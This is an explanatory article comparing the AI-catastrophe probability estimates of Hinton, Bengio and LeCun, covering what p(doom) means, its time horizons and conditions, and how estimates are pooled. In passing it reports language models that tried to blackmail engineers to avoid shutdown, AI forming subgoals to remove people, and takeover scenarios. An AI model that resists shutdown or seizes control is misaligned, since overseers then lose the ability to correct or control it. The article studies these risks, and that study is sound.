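# Should AI Pioneers State the Odds of Catastrophe? Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and the Scientific Standing of AI Risk

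## Who are the researchers, and what are they being asked to estimate?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind almost all current artificial intelligence. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, and both have at some point given a percentage for how likely that is. LeCun thinks the danger is negligible and is dismissive of such percentages. People in the field call a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future.

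That definition is more precise than ordinary usage. People differ in what they count as doom, how far ahead they look and what they assume people will do in the meantime, and they often don't say. So before comparing the three men's answers, it helps to know what question each one is answering.

### The prize and the prizewinners

The Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society that gives the award, announced it in March 2019. ACM (2019) credited the three with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections, and a deep one has many layers. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly.

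Hinton's best-known contribution is to that adjusting step. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed what a network could learn through backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, nearly halved the error rate in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. LeCun developed convolutional networks in the 1980s and first trained one on handwritten digits. These networks apply the same small feature detector across a whole image. Bengio's 2000 paper on language introduced word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and his group later introduced a form of attention, a mechanism for weighing which parts of an input matter. Today's chatbots rely on both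 ideas.

LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. Hinton left Google in 2023 and is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, according to the university's *Geoffrey Hinton*. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of the Mila research institute. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is a professor at New York University and executive chairman of a startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Yann LeCun*.

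LeCun considers large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, a dead end, and left Meta to build "world models" instead, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. AMI is a bet on that technical opinion, which is also relevant context for the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Where p(doom) came from

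The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for self-described rationalists, who try to reason in explicit probabilities. The programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic, wondered in the comment why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. Tyler suggested attention-seeking and marketing as explanations, writing that "Doom sells." People who use the term have faced the same suspicion ever since.

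The term turned up again in conversations among AI safety researchers in 2021 and spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to speak out. Late that year Business Insider introduced it as new tech slang, alongside "rizz", and explained that a high p(doom) makes you a "doomer". By then people were using the number for social purposes as well as to state an estimate. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that it had become a mark of membership for people worried about AI and an easy target for everyone else.

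A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that "P(doom)" can mean either the probability that a bad outcome happens or the probability that one is already inevitable. People who use the term nearly always mean the first, but someone new to it could easily assume the second.

### Outcome, horizon and conditions

A usable estimate has to specify an outcome. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led the team at OpenAI that tried to make AI systems do what people intend, published several guesses in 2023, each for a different outcome. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents them as a breakdown. Christiano gave a 22 percent chance to an AI takeover, 20 percent to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46 percent to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future"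 within those ten years. Any of these could be called Christiano's p(doom), and the largest is more than twice the smallest.

Of the 20 percentage points for mass death, 11 come from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war in a period of rapid change. Christiano put the chance of any takeover at 22%, so most people stay alive in roughly half of the takeovers he imagined. Reading "takeover" as extinction therefore misreads the estimate by a factor of about two. The confusion can be much greater, since some people expect AI to kill almost everyone and still put their p(doom) near zero because a few thousand survivors would mean humanity had not died out.

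An estimate also needs a time horizon, the period it covers. King found people using p(doom) to mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, but also within 80 to 200 years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) also gives about 10 percent for AI, but over the coming century, and it also counts futures in which people survive but their long-term prospects are destroyed.

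The two estimates can be compared as annual hazards. An annual hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard *h*, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. Ten percent over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, and at that rate the chance over a century would be 65 percent. Ten percent over a hundred years is about 0.1 percent a year, or 1 percent a decade. The yearly risk therefore differs tenfold, even before accounting for the difference in outcome.

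Few people in this debate would accept the simplification that the hazard is constant. Many expect the danger to be concentrated in the years just after AI overtakes human ability. If that moment falls within both horizons, the short and long estimates are nearly equal. The horizon matters most for people who think powerful AI is far off. Someone who believes that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and that whatever eventually does will be very hard to control, would give a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100 without contradiction.

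Then there are the conditions. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened, and many quoted figures are silently conditional on someone building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems,

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI)

where the bar means "given". Someone who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by some date, and gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, can honestly answer either "10 percent" or "20 percent".

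An estimate also depends on what people do about the risk, and this is probably the condition speakers most often forget to state. Christiano's estimate of 15 percent for a takeover by AI systems that humans build (part of the 22 percent) allows for the precautions he expected people to take. Assuming no effort to prevent a takeover, he raised it to about 50 percent, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent scenario. An estimate that assumes no new regulation and one that assumes a strict international regime are answers to different questions. If a speaker gives a low number because they expect governments to step in, but doesn't say so, listeners may take the number as a reason for governments to stay out.

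### What kind of probability this is

Some probabilities come from counting. An insurer estimates the chance that a 60-year-old will die within the year from how many 60-year-olds died in past years. Statisticians call the group being counted a reference class. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* treats the figure as a subjective probability, which is how strongly a person expects something on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. It notes that a p(doom) of 20 percent does not mean doom has followed in 20 percent of some set of earlier cases. Such beliefs can still be well or badly founded, and a forecaster who makes hundreds of predictions can check whether events given 20 percent happen about a fifth of the time. This check is impossible for a single estimate of a one-time event. Christiano told readers to treat his estimates as having "0.5 significant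 figures" and admitted that he might answer the same question with 33 percent one day and 66 the next.

### What the award is evidence of

If the number is a degree of belief, a good deal depends on whose belief it is, which is why the Turing Award comes up so often. The prize recognises work "of lasting and major technical importance to the computer field", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, and Yoshua Bengio honored with the Turing Award*. The award committee judged methods that had already proved themselves. It was not looking for evidence of forecasting skill, which would be a long record of dated predictions scored against clear outcomes.

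The three showed little sign of special foresight at the time. In 2019 *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, reported LeCun's remark that the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. Asked about dangers, Hinton named autonomous weapons, and LeCun named state surveillance and biased corporate algorithms. Bengio said in the same article that human-level AI "might take a very long time". Four years later he thought it had an even chance of arriving within a decade. He was right to change his mind as the evidence changed, but the expertise that won him the prize had not enabled him to predict, in the year he received it, how fast the field was about to move.

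A better argument for trusting their instincts is that all three stuck with neural networks for decades and turned out to be right, which amounts to a difficult prediction that came true. When Hinton began graduate work in 1972, neural networks were in disrepute, and "people thought I was just completely crazy", he told the magazine. But this was only one prediction, and all three made it, so it doesn't help anyone choose between Hinton and LeCun now. A prize for discoveries also selects people whose unlikely ideas succeeded. And LeCun himself says that "experimental results" finally won over the doubters, but nobody can produce such results for human extinction.

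Few people know more than the laureates about the technical questions that partly determine a p(doom), such as whether training can reliably give a system the aims its makers want. But a p(doom) also depends on how companies compete, what governments forbid and what malicious users attempt, and the laureates' technical expertise gives them no particular advantage in predicting these.

### Four ways to answer

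When asked for a p(doom), some people give a number. Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent, and Bengio said about 20 percent in 2023.

Others offer a comparison. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes LeCun calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This sets an upper limit on the risk, though it sounds more modest than a percentage. The limit depends on the listener, since someone who puts the chance of nuclear holocaust at 5 percent will take the AI risk to be well under 5 percent, while someone who puts it at half a percent will infer a limit ten times lower.

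Researchers can also warn without giving a number. King recommends this for general audiences, with sentences like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology", because most people find explicit probabilities strange and can easily dismiss an unfamiliar claim in an unfamiliar format. Christiano, who had published all those percentages in 2023, gave none in his September 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board. According to Axios, he wrote that he expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if it was built without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

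Some critics reject the question. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way of expressing the strength of a belief. People who reject the number can hold almost any view of the danger. King wants to drop p(doom) because it gets in the way of warning people, while other critics think there is little to warn about.

The same person can give more than one of these answers, sometimes in a single interview. LeCun makes his nuclear comparison while saying that any guess is a wild one. Hinton says much the same about guesses but still gives a number.

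## What numbers has Hinton given, and what does he say they mean?

Hinton usually gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent. Since 2024 he has used it both for AI wiping out humanity and for AI taking control, sometimes within 30 years and often with no stated period. He has also said that his own estimate is much higher.

### From a refusal to a range

At first Hinton declined to give a figure. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him whether anyone could put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, an online post that transcribes the exchange, he placed it between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added that it was "not inconceivable". The post was a response to news articles that were repeating the last phrase, often without the rest.

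Six weeks later, as he was leaving Google, Hinton sounded more definite. He says in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" and now sees "a significant chance" of it. *‘We may be history’* (2023), a version of the same interview in The Spectator Australia, adds that he had been unable to sleep for months.

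Hinton's first estimate, in 2023, was about 10 percent. Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, reported that he raised it in December 2024, when he told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that the chance of human extinction within 30 years was 10 to 20 percent. ZME Science quotes the same answer. According to Madhyamam Online, he raised it because people have never had to manage anything more intelligent than themselves. That was just as good a reason to worry in 2023, so it doesn't explain an increase.

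The range of 10 to 20 percent wasn't new either. Hinton had given it earlier in 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He said then that he personally put the risk above 50 percent, but gave the lower range to take account of the many people who thought the risk was smaller. Radio 4 listeners heard the range as a rise from 10 percent, though it was less than half of Hinton's personal estimate.

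### One range, several outcomes

He repeated the range in 2025, but for different outcomes. In April he told CBS that the chance of AI taking control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", as Fortune reported. He then narrowed this to 10 to 20 percent, called it a "wild guess", and regretted agreeing with Elon Musk. CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* gives the same range for the same outcome. A few weeks later, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he called his 10 to 20 percent figure "just gut", according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

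In July the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Hinton. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises his estimate as a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. This outcome is broader than extinction, and the time frame is shorter than on Radio 4. In August Net FM (2025) reported a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "wipes out humanity" and gave no time frame. In December Hinton spoke to CNN, and Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…*, a transcript with a summary, records him again giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of a takeover.

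Christiano thinks that in about half of AI takeovers, most people would survive. On that view, a 10 to 20 percent chance of takeover means a 5 to 10 percent chance of mass death from one. Hinton uses the same range for both outcomes, so either he expects a takeover to kill nearly everyone or he isn't separating the two.

His account of how things could go wrong lends some support to the first reading. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him saying that even without a malicious user, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts because it helps with its task. Hinton worries that a system concerned mainly with its assigned goal, and not human welfare, could come to treat people as an obstacle. But this account of how a takeover could end in extinction doesn't indicate how often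 one would.

### *Newsnight* and after

Hinton gave his next figure on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, and reports of it differ. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him about an Anthropic researcher's claim that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) states that Hinton told the BBC the probability was "over" 10 percent, but the words it quotes are weaker: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

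凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider's coverage, also says Hinton accepted 10 percent. It attributes the original claim to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, whereas The News International and Axios attribute it to Evan Hubinger. The quotation is a better guide to Hinton's answer than the paraphrase. He agreed that someone else's round number was reasonable, and "over 10 percent" was part of the claim he was responding to.

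Hinton gave no new figure to The Guardian in October. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that interview, restates his earlier figure as 10 to 20 percent over "the coming decades". In November he spoke to Channel 4 News. The headline, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), compares the danger to a nuclear accident that was terrible but killed a tiny fraction of humanity.

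The table puts the answers in order.

| Date | Interview | Figure | Outcome | Horizon reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | "Naught percent" to "100 percent" | Extinction | None |
| 2023 | Earlier figure, cited in December 2024 | About 10% | Extinction | None |
| 2024 | METR | Above 50% (personal); 10–20% (allowing for others' views) | Existential catastrophe | None |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4, *Today* | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
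| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI takes control | None |
| Mid-2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* | 10–20% | Extinction | None |
| July 2025 | Nicholas Thompson | 20% | Catastrophic harm | 20 years |
| December 2025 | CNN | 10–20% | AI takes control | None |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Extinction | 10 years |
| October 2026 | The Guardian | No new figure | Extinction | "Coming decades", for the earlier 10–20% |

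### How more than 50 percent became 10 to 20

Hinton gave METR two estimates. His personal estimate, the probability he reaches from his own reasoning before adjusting for what others think, is above 50 percent. The pooled estimate, which combines the views of several people, is 10 to 20 percent. Pooling is reasonable because if people who know about as much as Hinton look at the same evidence and reach a far lower estimate, he has some reason to doubt his own judgement.

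There are many ways to pool, though, and they can give very different results. Take three people who put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, 20 percent and 0.01 percent. (These are assumed views, chosen to make the arithmetic clear.) The plain average is

(50 + 20 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 23 percent.

Another common method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three views become odds of 1, 0.25 and roughly 0.0001. The geometric mean multiplies them together and takes the cube root:

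(1 × 0.25 × 0.0001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.029.

Converted back to a probability, that is about 3 percent. The median, which is simply the middle view, is 20 percent.

The two means differ because the sceptic's estimate affects the geometric mean far more than the plain average. If the sceptic moves from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, the plain average goes from 23.3 to 23.7 percent, while the geometric mean rises from about 3 percent to 12. The plain average is therefore nearly the same whether the sceptic is doubtful or extremely confident. Using the geometric mean gives extreme confidence a great deal of influence, which makes sense only if the sceptic has good grounds for it.

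Hinton has never stated a rule for combining his own estimate with other people's, and he probably doesn't have one, so it is impossible to tell from his answer how much he defers to them. Suppose he starts at 50 percent, considers a single sceptic at 0.01 percent, and arrives at 15, the middle of his range. If he took a weighted average, he gave the sceptic's view 70 percent of the weight, more than he gave his own. If he took a weighted geometric mean of the odds, he gave it only 19 percent.

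Pooled figures also cause problems for anyone combining experts' views. A journalist who averages Hinton's 15 percent with the sceptic's 0.01 percent gets 7.5 percent, but this counts the sceptic twice, because Hinton's figure already includes the sceptic's view. Using Hinton's personal estimate of 50 percent instead would give an average of 25 percent. A personal estimate is more useful to someone collecting opinions, though the pooled one may be better for someone who will hear only from Hinton.

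This explanation is in some tension with his later description of the range as a gut feeling, because going by what he told METR, his gut feeling is above 50 percent. His interview on *The Diary of a CEO* suggests a way to reconcile the two accounts. He said that LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, were both at extremes, and that the truth lay somewhere between them. He may therefore have pooled the two camps' views crudely, by choosing a number between them by feel.

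Another of his remarks suggests how optimistic the lower figure is. "If we can't figure out a solution, we will be toast", he says in a clip at the start of CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). Taken literally, this means that the probability of catastrophe is close to 100 percent if people don't find a solution. For the overall risk to be only 10 to 20 percent, he would have to think there is an 80 to 90 percent chance that people find a solution in time or never need one. His personal estimate implies that this chance is less than even.

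### The same percentage over a shorter period

Hinton's number has changed little since 2024, but his timeline has become much shorter. According to 凤凰网, he said on *Newsnight* that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. He said other people expect it much sooner.

This could make a threefold difference to the annual hazard. If the hazard is constant, 10 percent over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year, while 10 percent over 10 years is about 1.05 percent a year. At the *Newsnight* rate, the risk over the 30 years Hinton discussed on Radio 4 would be 27 percent, well above the range he gave there. Yet a reader who compared "10 to 20 percent" in 2024 with "10 percent" in 2026 might easily conclude that he had become less worried.

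Readers could also mistake a change in the headline figure for a change in the yearly risk. In July 2025 Hinton gave a figure of 20 percent over 20 years, which works out at about 1.11 percent a year, almost the same as the *Newsnight* rate. The headline figure had halved in 14 months, but the implied yearly risk had barely changed. This comparison sets aside that the first estimate was for catastrophic harm and the second for extinction.

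Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification that fits Hinton's views poorly, since he expects the danger to come from machines that are smarter than people. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, that Hinton expected such machines soon. Hinton's shrinking time horizon may refer to their arrival rather than to the catastrophe, since he told The New York Times in 2023 that he had once thought smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away.

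Another Fortune article describes his estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humans after the development of superintelligence. This is a conditional probability, so it can stay the same even if superintelligence seems closer. For example, someone might put the conditional risk at 15 percent and expect any catastrophe to happen soon after superintelligence arrives. In 2024 this person might give superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving within 10 years and a 70 percent chance within 30, then raise those chances to 60 and 95 percent by 2026.

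This person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe within 10 years has then risen from 1.5 percent to 9 percent, while their estimate for 30 years has risen only from 10.5 percent to about 14 percent. They could truthfully have answered "15 percent" both before and after the change when asked about the danger of superintelligence, even though they now think the coming decade is six times as dangerous. Hinton has never given figures like these, so nobody can tell how far his own view of the next decade has shifted.

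### What he says the number is for

Hinton treats the figure as a guess rather than a measurement. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN, in a remark quoted by Axios. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, an early account of his worries, he says "Nobody really knows what's going to happen" and "I'm just sounding the alarm." He told *The Diary of a CEO* that his main mission now is to warn people.

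In the Guardian interview, Hinton responded to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had called the figure "not grounded on science". According to Constantin, Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific but was pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would get on a bus if they were told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

The charge of false precision is that a number suggests more knowledge than the speaker has, and Hinton more or less admits that his does. But "10 to 20 percent, but it's a wild guess" is not a very precise statement. The second half tends to get lost, as it did in Net FM's report. People in the field may supply the caveat themselves, but a radio audience has no reason to. Axios reported that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

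The podcast host keenon, in *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating ‘Alien Beings’*, reads the range as Hinton admitting that he has no more idea than anyone else. This goes too far, because Hinton rules out some answers. On *Newsnight* he said that putting the risk at only 1 percent would be silly, and then repeated that nobody knows how to estimate it. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because knowing that 1 percent is too low seems to require some estimate of the risk.

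Hinton could reply that it takes less knowledge to reject a number than to choose one. Anyone who puts the odds at 1 percent is 99 percent confident of avoiding the catastrophe, and that much confidence about an unprecedented technology needs a good argument. But he also needs positive reasons for thinking this disaster is likely, because if ignorance were enough, every unprecedented disaster anyone can imagine would have a probability above 1 percent.

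Hinton does offer some support for his numbers. On Radio 4 he cited a mother and her baby as one of the few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. In the interview with Thompson he pointed to language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, and he told The Guardian that people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction until it happened. This is decent evidence that AI systems can behave in ways their makers don't want. It is much weaker evidence that people will fail to stop them, and someone could accept all of it and still put the odds at 2 percent, or half a percent. Hinton told CBS that "pretty much all the experts" would agree on a figure above 1 percent, but LeCun, who says he has "zero concerns" about extinction, obviously doesn't.

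Hinton's bus comparison would still support caution if his number were ten times too high, because most people wouldn't board a bus with a 1 percent chance of crashing either. The comparison is less useful for deciding how much caution to take. Basic safety testing is worthwhile even if the risk is very low. Whether to halt AI development for years is a harder question, and the answer could well depend on whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. It also depends on what people would lose by waiting. A passenger loses very little by staying off a bus, but giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up whatever good it could do.

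Hinton therefore concedes the criticism of his figure, but his explanation partly defends his warning against it. Calling something a serious risk only means that it is too likely to ignore, and a rough guess can support that claim unless it is wrong by a factor of a hundred or so. His choice of guess is still odd. If he wants people to know how worried he is, he should give the figure above 50 percent. If he wants to convey what informed people think, he would need to say whose views he included and how he combined them. He usually does neither, and news reports present 10 to 20 percent as his own estimate.

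## How did Bengio reach 20 percent, and does he still use a number?

Hinton called his range "just gut". Bengio came closer to a calculation, and he published a method before he gave a number. In July 2023 he told the Australian ABC programme *Background Briefing* that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". The remark appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of a book about AI and extinction. Bengio had spent several weeks asking people to "convince me that we shouldn't worry", and nobody had convinced him.

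Two of his inputs appear in a footnote to PrivacyTools' copy of Wikipedia's "P(doom)" article. Bengio gave AI a 50 percent chance of reaching human-level capabilities within a decade. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity "at scale". If the second figure assumes the first event, multiplying the two gives more than 25 percent, which is already above his answer of 20 percent. He may have been speaking loosely, or may have allowed for the chance that humanity defends itself, which is a step in his published method. "More than 50 percent" could mean 51 or 90, so these inputs aren't enough to calculate any allowance he made for defence.

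### Four statements and a formula

The method is in Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he posted on 24 June 2023, about three weeks before ABC published the figure. Most of it is a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who is worried. It opens with a poll, because Bengio found it easier to think about a chain of fairly well-defined events than to guess at catastrophe directly. He asks readers to put a probability on four statements, where "superhuman" AI means AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks:

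- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: Given A, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if the AI achieved it.
- C: Given A, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: Even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect humanity from catastrophe.

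He then approximates the risk as

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

where PA is the probability of A, and so on. PB, PC and PD are conditional probabilities. The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. To get it, Bengio multiplies the chance that nobody gives a malicious instruction, 1 − PB, by the chance that nobody creates a misaligned system, 1 − PC. This is the chance of avoiding both, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail.

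Bengio doesn't give his own values in the FAQ. The inputs in this table are illustrations and not his.

| Outlook | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Pessimistic | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 48% |

In the first row, the chance of avoiding both B and C is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of at least one is 0.51. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.204, or about 20 percent. This matches Bengio's figure but isn't evidence that he used these inputs, because very different inputs give the same result. Someone who is certain that B or C will follow from A, but gives the defences a 60 percent chance of holding, also gets 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 percent.

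The pessimist and the optimist differ only about fourfold on each of the three factors, but because the factors are multiplied together, the pessimist's risk is about 63 times the optimist's. Two people can therefore be much closer in their view of the world than in their p(doom)s.

### What the formula assumes

All four statements assume "no structural and relevant regulatory change". The formula therefore estimates the risk if governments carry on roughly as they were in 2023, and Bengio was writing to persuade them to act differently. Anyone who expects new rules would put the overall risk lower. For example, if the risk is 20 percent without regulation and 5 percent with it, and regulation has an even chance of arriving, the overall risk is 12.5 percent. The two inputs ABC reported do not include this condition, so it is unclear whether Bengio's 20 percent was a forecast or a warning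 about inaction.

Multiplying 1 − PB by 1 − PC also treats B and C as independent once A has happened, which they probably aren't. Malice and carelessness are both more likely in a world where anyone can run a superhuman AI than in one where access is guarded. The risk in the first row would be 12 percent if B and C always happened together (a middle factor of 0.3) and 24 percent if they never did (a middle factor of 0.6). Assuming independence therefore probably makes the formula's answer a little too high, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

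A bigger problem is that A has a ten-year deadline and the other statements have none. The result is the chance that cheap superhuman AI becomes possible within ten years and leads to catastrophe at some later point, possibly decades away. It leaves out superhuman AI that takes eleven years to arrive, and any system that only the richest companies can afford, however dangerous it is.

The outcome Bengio estimates is also broader than existential catastrophe. He counts futures in which a large fraction of humanity dies and those in which "human rights and democracy are severely hurt". If he meant the same thing when he spoke to ABC, his 20 percent isn't comparable with Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction, though the two figures often appear side by side.

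Because nobody knows the four probabilities, Bengio recommends taking a range of values, perhaps from a poll of experts, calculating the risk for each set and then averaging the results. If the three rows of the table are three experts' answers, their average risk is 23 percent. Averaging the experts' inputs first and then applying the formula gives only 15 percent. The first method gives a higher figure because the pessimist assigns a high probability to every step, and those probabilities are multiplied together. Someone who multiplies typical values for each step will therefore tend to understate the experts' average risk.

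Bengio had given the poll to some AI researchers himself. He cites the spread of their answers as support for the idea that superhuman AI might be only a decade away, but he doesn't publish the answers. It is therefore unclear whether "I got around, like, 20 percent" was his own estimate or a pooled one.

### What the breakdown is good for

Because Bengio splits his percentage into four steps, a critic can accept three and dispute the fourth. The split also makes it easier to see why someone's estimate has changed. In the FAQ he says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his forecast for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. On the earlier forecast, A had almost no chance of coming true within ten years, so the formula would have given a risk close to zero whatever he thought about malice or defences. The change in timing alone could account for most of the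 rise in his estimate.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all changed their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence. GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks* reports his view that people exaggerate the split among scientists. He thinks he and LeCun agree that the danger is possible, but disagree about how soon it could come and how well industry can contain it. These are disagreements about A and D in the formula.

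The breakdown also shows that some steps matter less than they seem to. In the FAQ, the sceptic asks why anyone would tell a computer to destroy humanity. Bengio points to Chaos-GPT, a 2023 stunt in which someone gave that goal to an AI agent far too weak to achieve it. If people try this as a joke with a weak system, 30 percent looks low for PB, the chance that anyone ever tries it with a strong one. Setting PB close to 1 makes C almost irrelevant and reduces the formula to PA × (1 − PD). With the other inputs from the first row, the risk doubles to 40 percent.

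The argument then depends mostly on D, the hardest of the four to judge. If many people can make the attempt, the defences have to work every time. If they stop each attack with 99 percent reliability, the chance of stopping 100 independent attacks is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Someone could therefore think the defences are very good and still give D less than an even chance. On the other hand, D allows only for "existing defensive measures", and people would presumably build new ones as AI improved. The FAQ's sceptic suggests using good AI systems to fight bad ones. Bengio agrees that this could help but says people would first need to know how to make the good ones safe.

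Bengio also uses the formula to argue for a policy. He claims that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. This is true if every user is equally likely to cause trouble and acts independently. In the first row, the chance of B or C would drop from 51 percent to about 0.07 percent, and the overall risk from 20 percent to about 0.03 percent, a reduction of roughly 700 times. The claim is less convincing if the danger comes from the users who keep their access. Keeping everyone else out wouldn't prevent the scenario that worries Bengio most in the FAQ, where a developer finds a better algorithm and suddenly holds something like dynamite.

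The formula can expose a disagreement but not settle it, because PB and PD are as much a matter of judgement as p(doom) itself, and nobody has a track record of estimating either. Bengio more or less concedes this when he writes that answering the poll properly takes expertise in several fields besides AI. Multiplying several guesses may also look more rigorous than making a single guess without being more accurate. The formula's advantage is that readers can put in their own values, which Bengio invites them to do before and after reading his arguments.

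### From 20 percent to "even a 1% chance"

The July 2023 figure appears to be the last percentage that Bengio gave as his own estimate. More recently, he has used 1 percent as a hypothetical. In October 2025 he told The Wall Street Journal that extinction, and lesser disasters "like destroying our democracies", would be so bad that "even if there was only a 1% chance" of one, that would be unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported the remark along with his prediction that major risks could appear in five to ten years. He repeated the argument in April 2026 in an interview with Wiblin, the host at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems.

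The 1 percent is a level of risk that Bengio would refuse to accept. His own estimate could be 2 percent or 50. The figure makes more concrete an argument he was already making before he gave the 20 percent, so the argument didn't replace that estimate. One of the FAQ's main points was already that even a small probability deserves attention when the harm could be so large. GZERO Media describes Bengio making the same case with the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a grave danger without waiting for certainty.

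Like Hinton's bus comparison, the argument holds even if Bengio's 20 percent is far too high. But it still depends on some estimate of the risk. Some people put the risk of extinction at less than one in a million a year, so a 1 percent threshold gives them no reason to act. Bengio needs some grounds for thinking the risk is higher than that.

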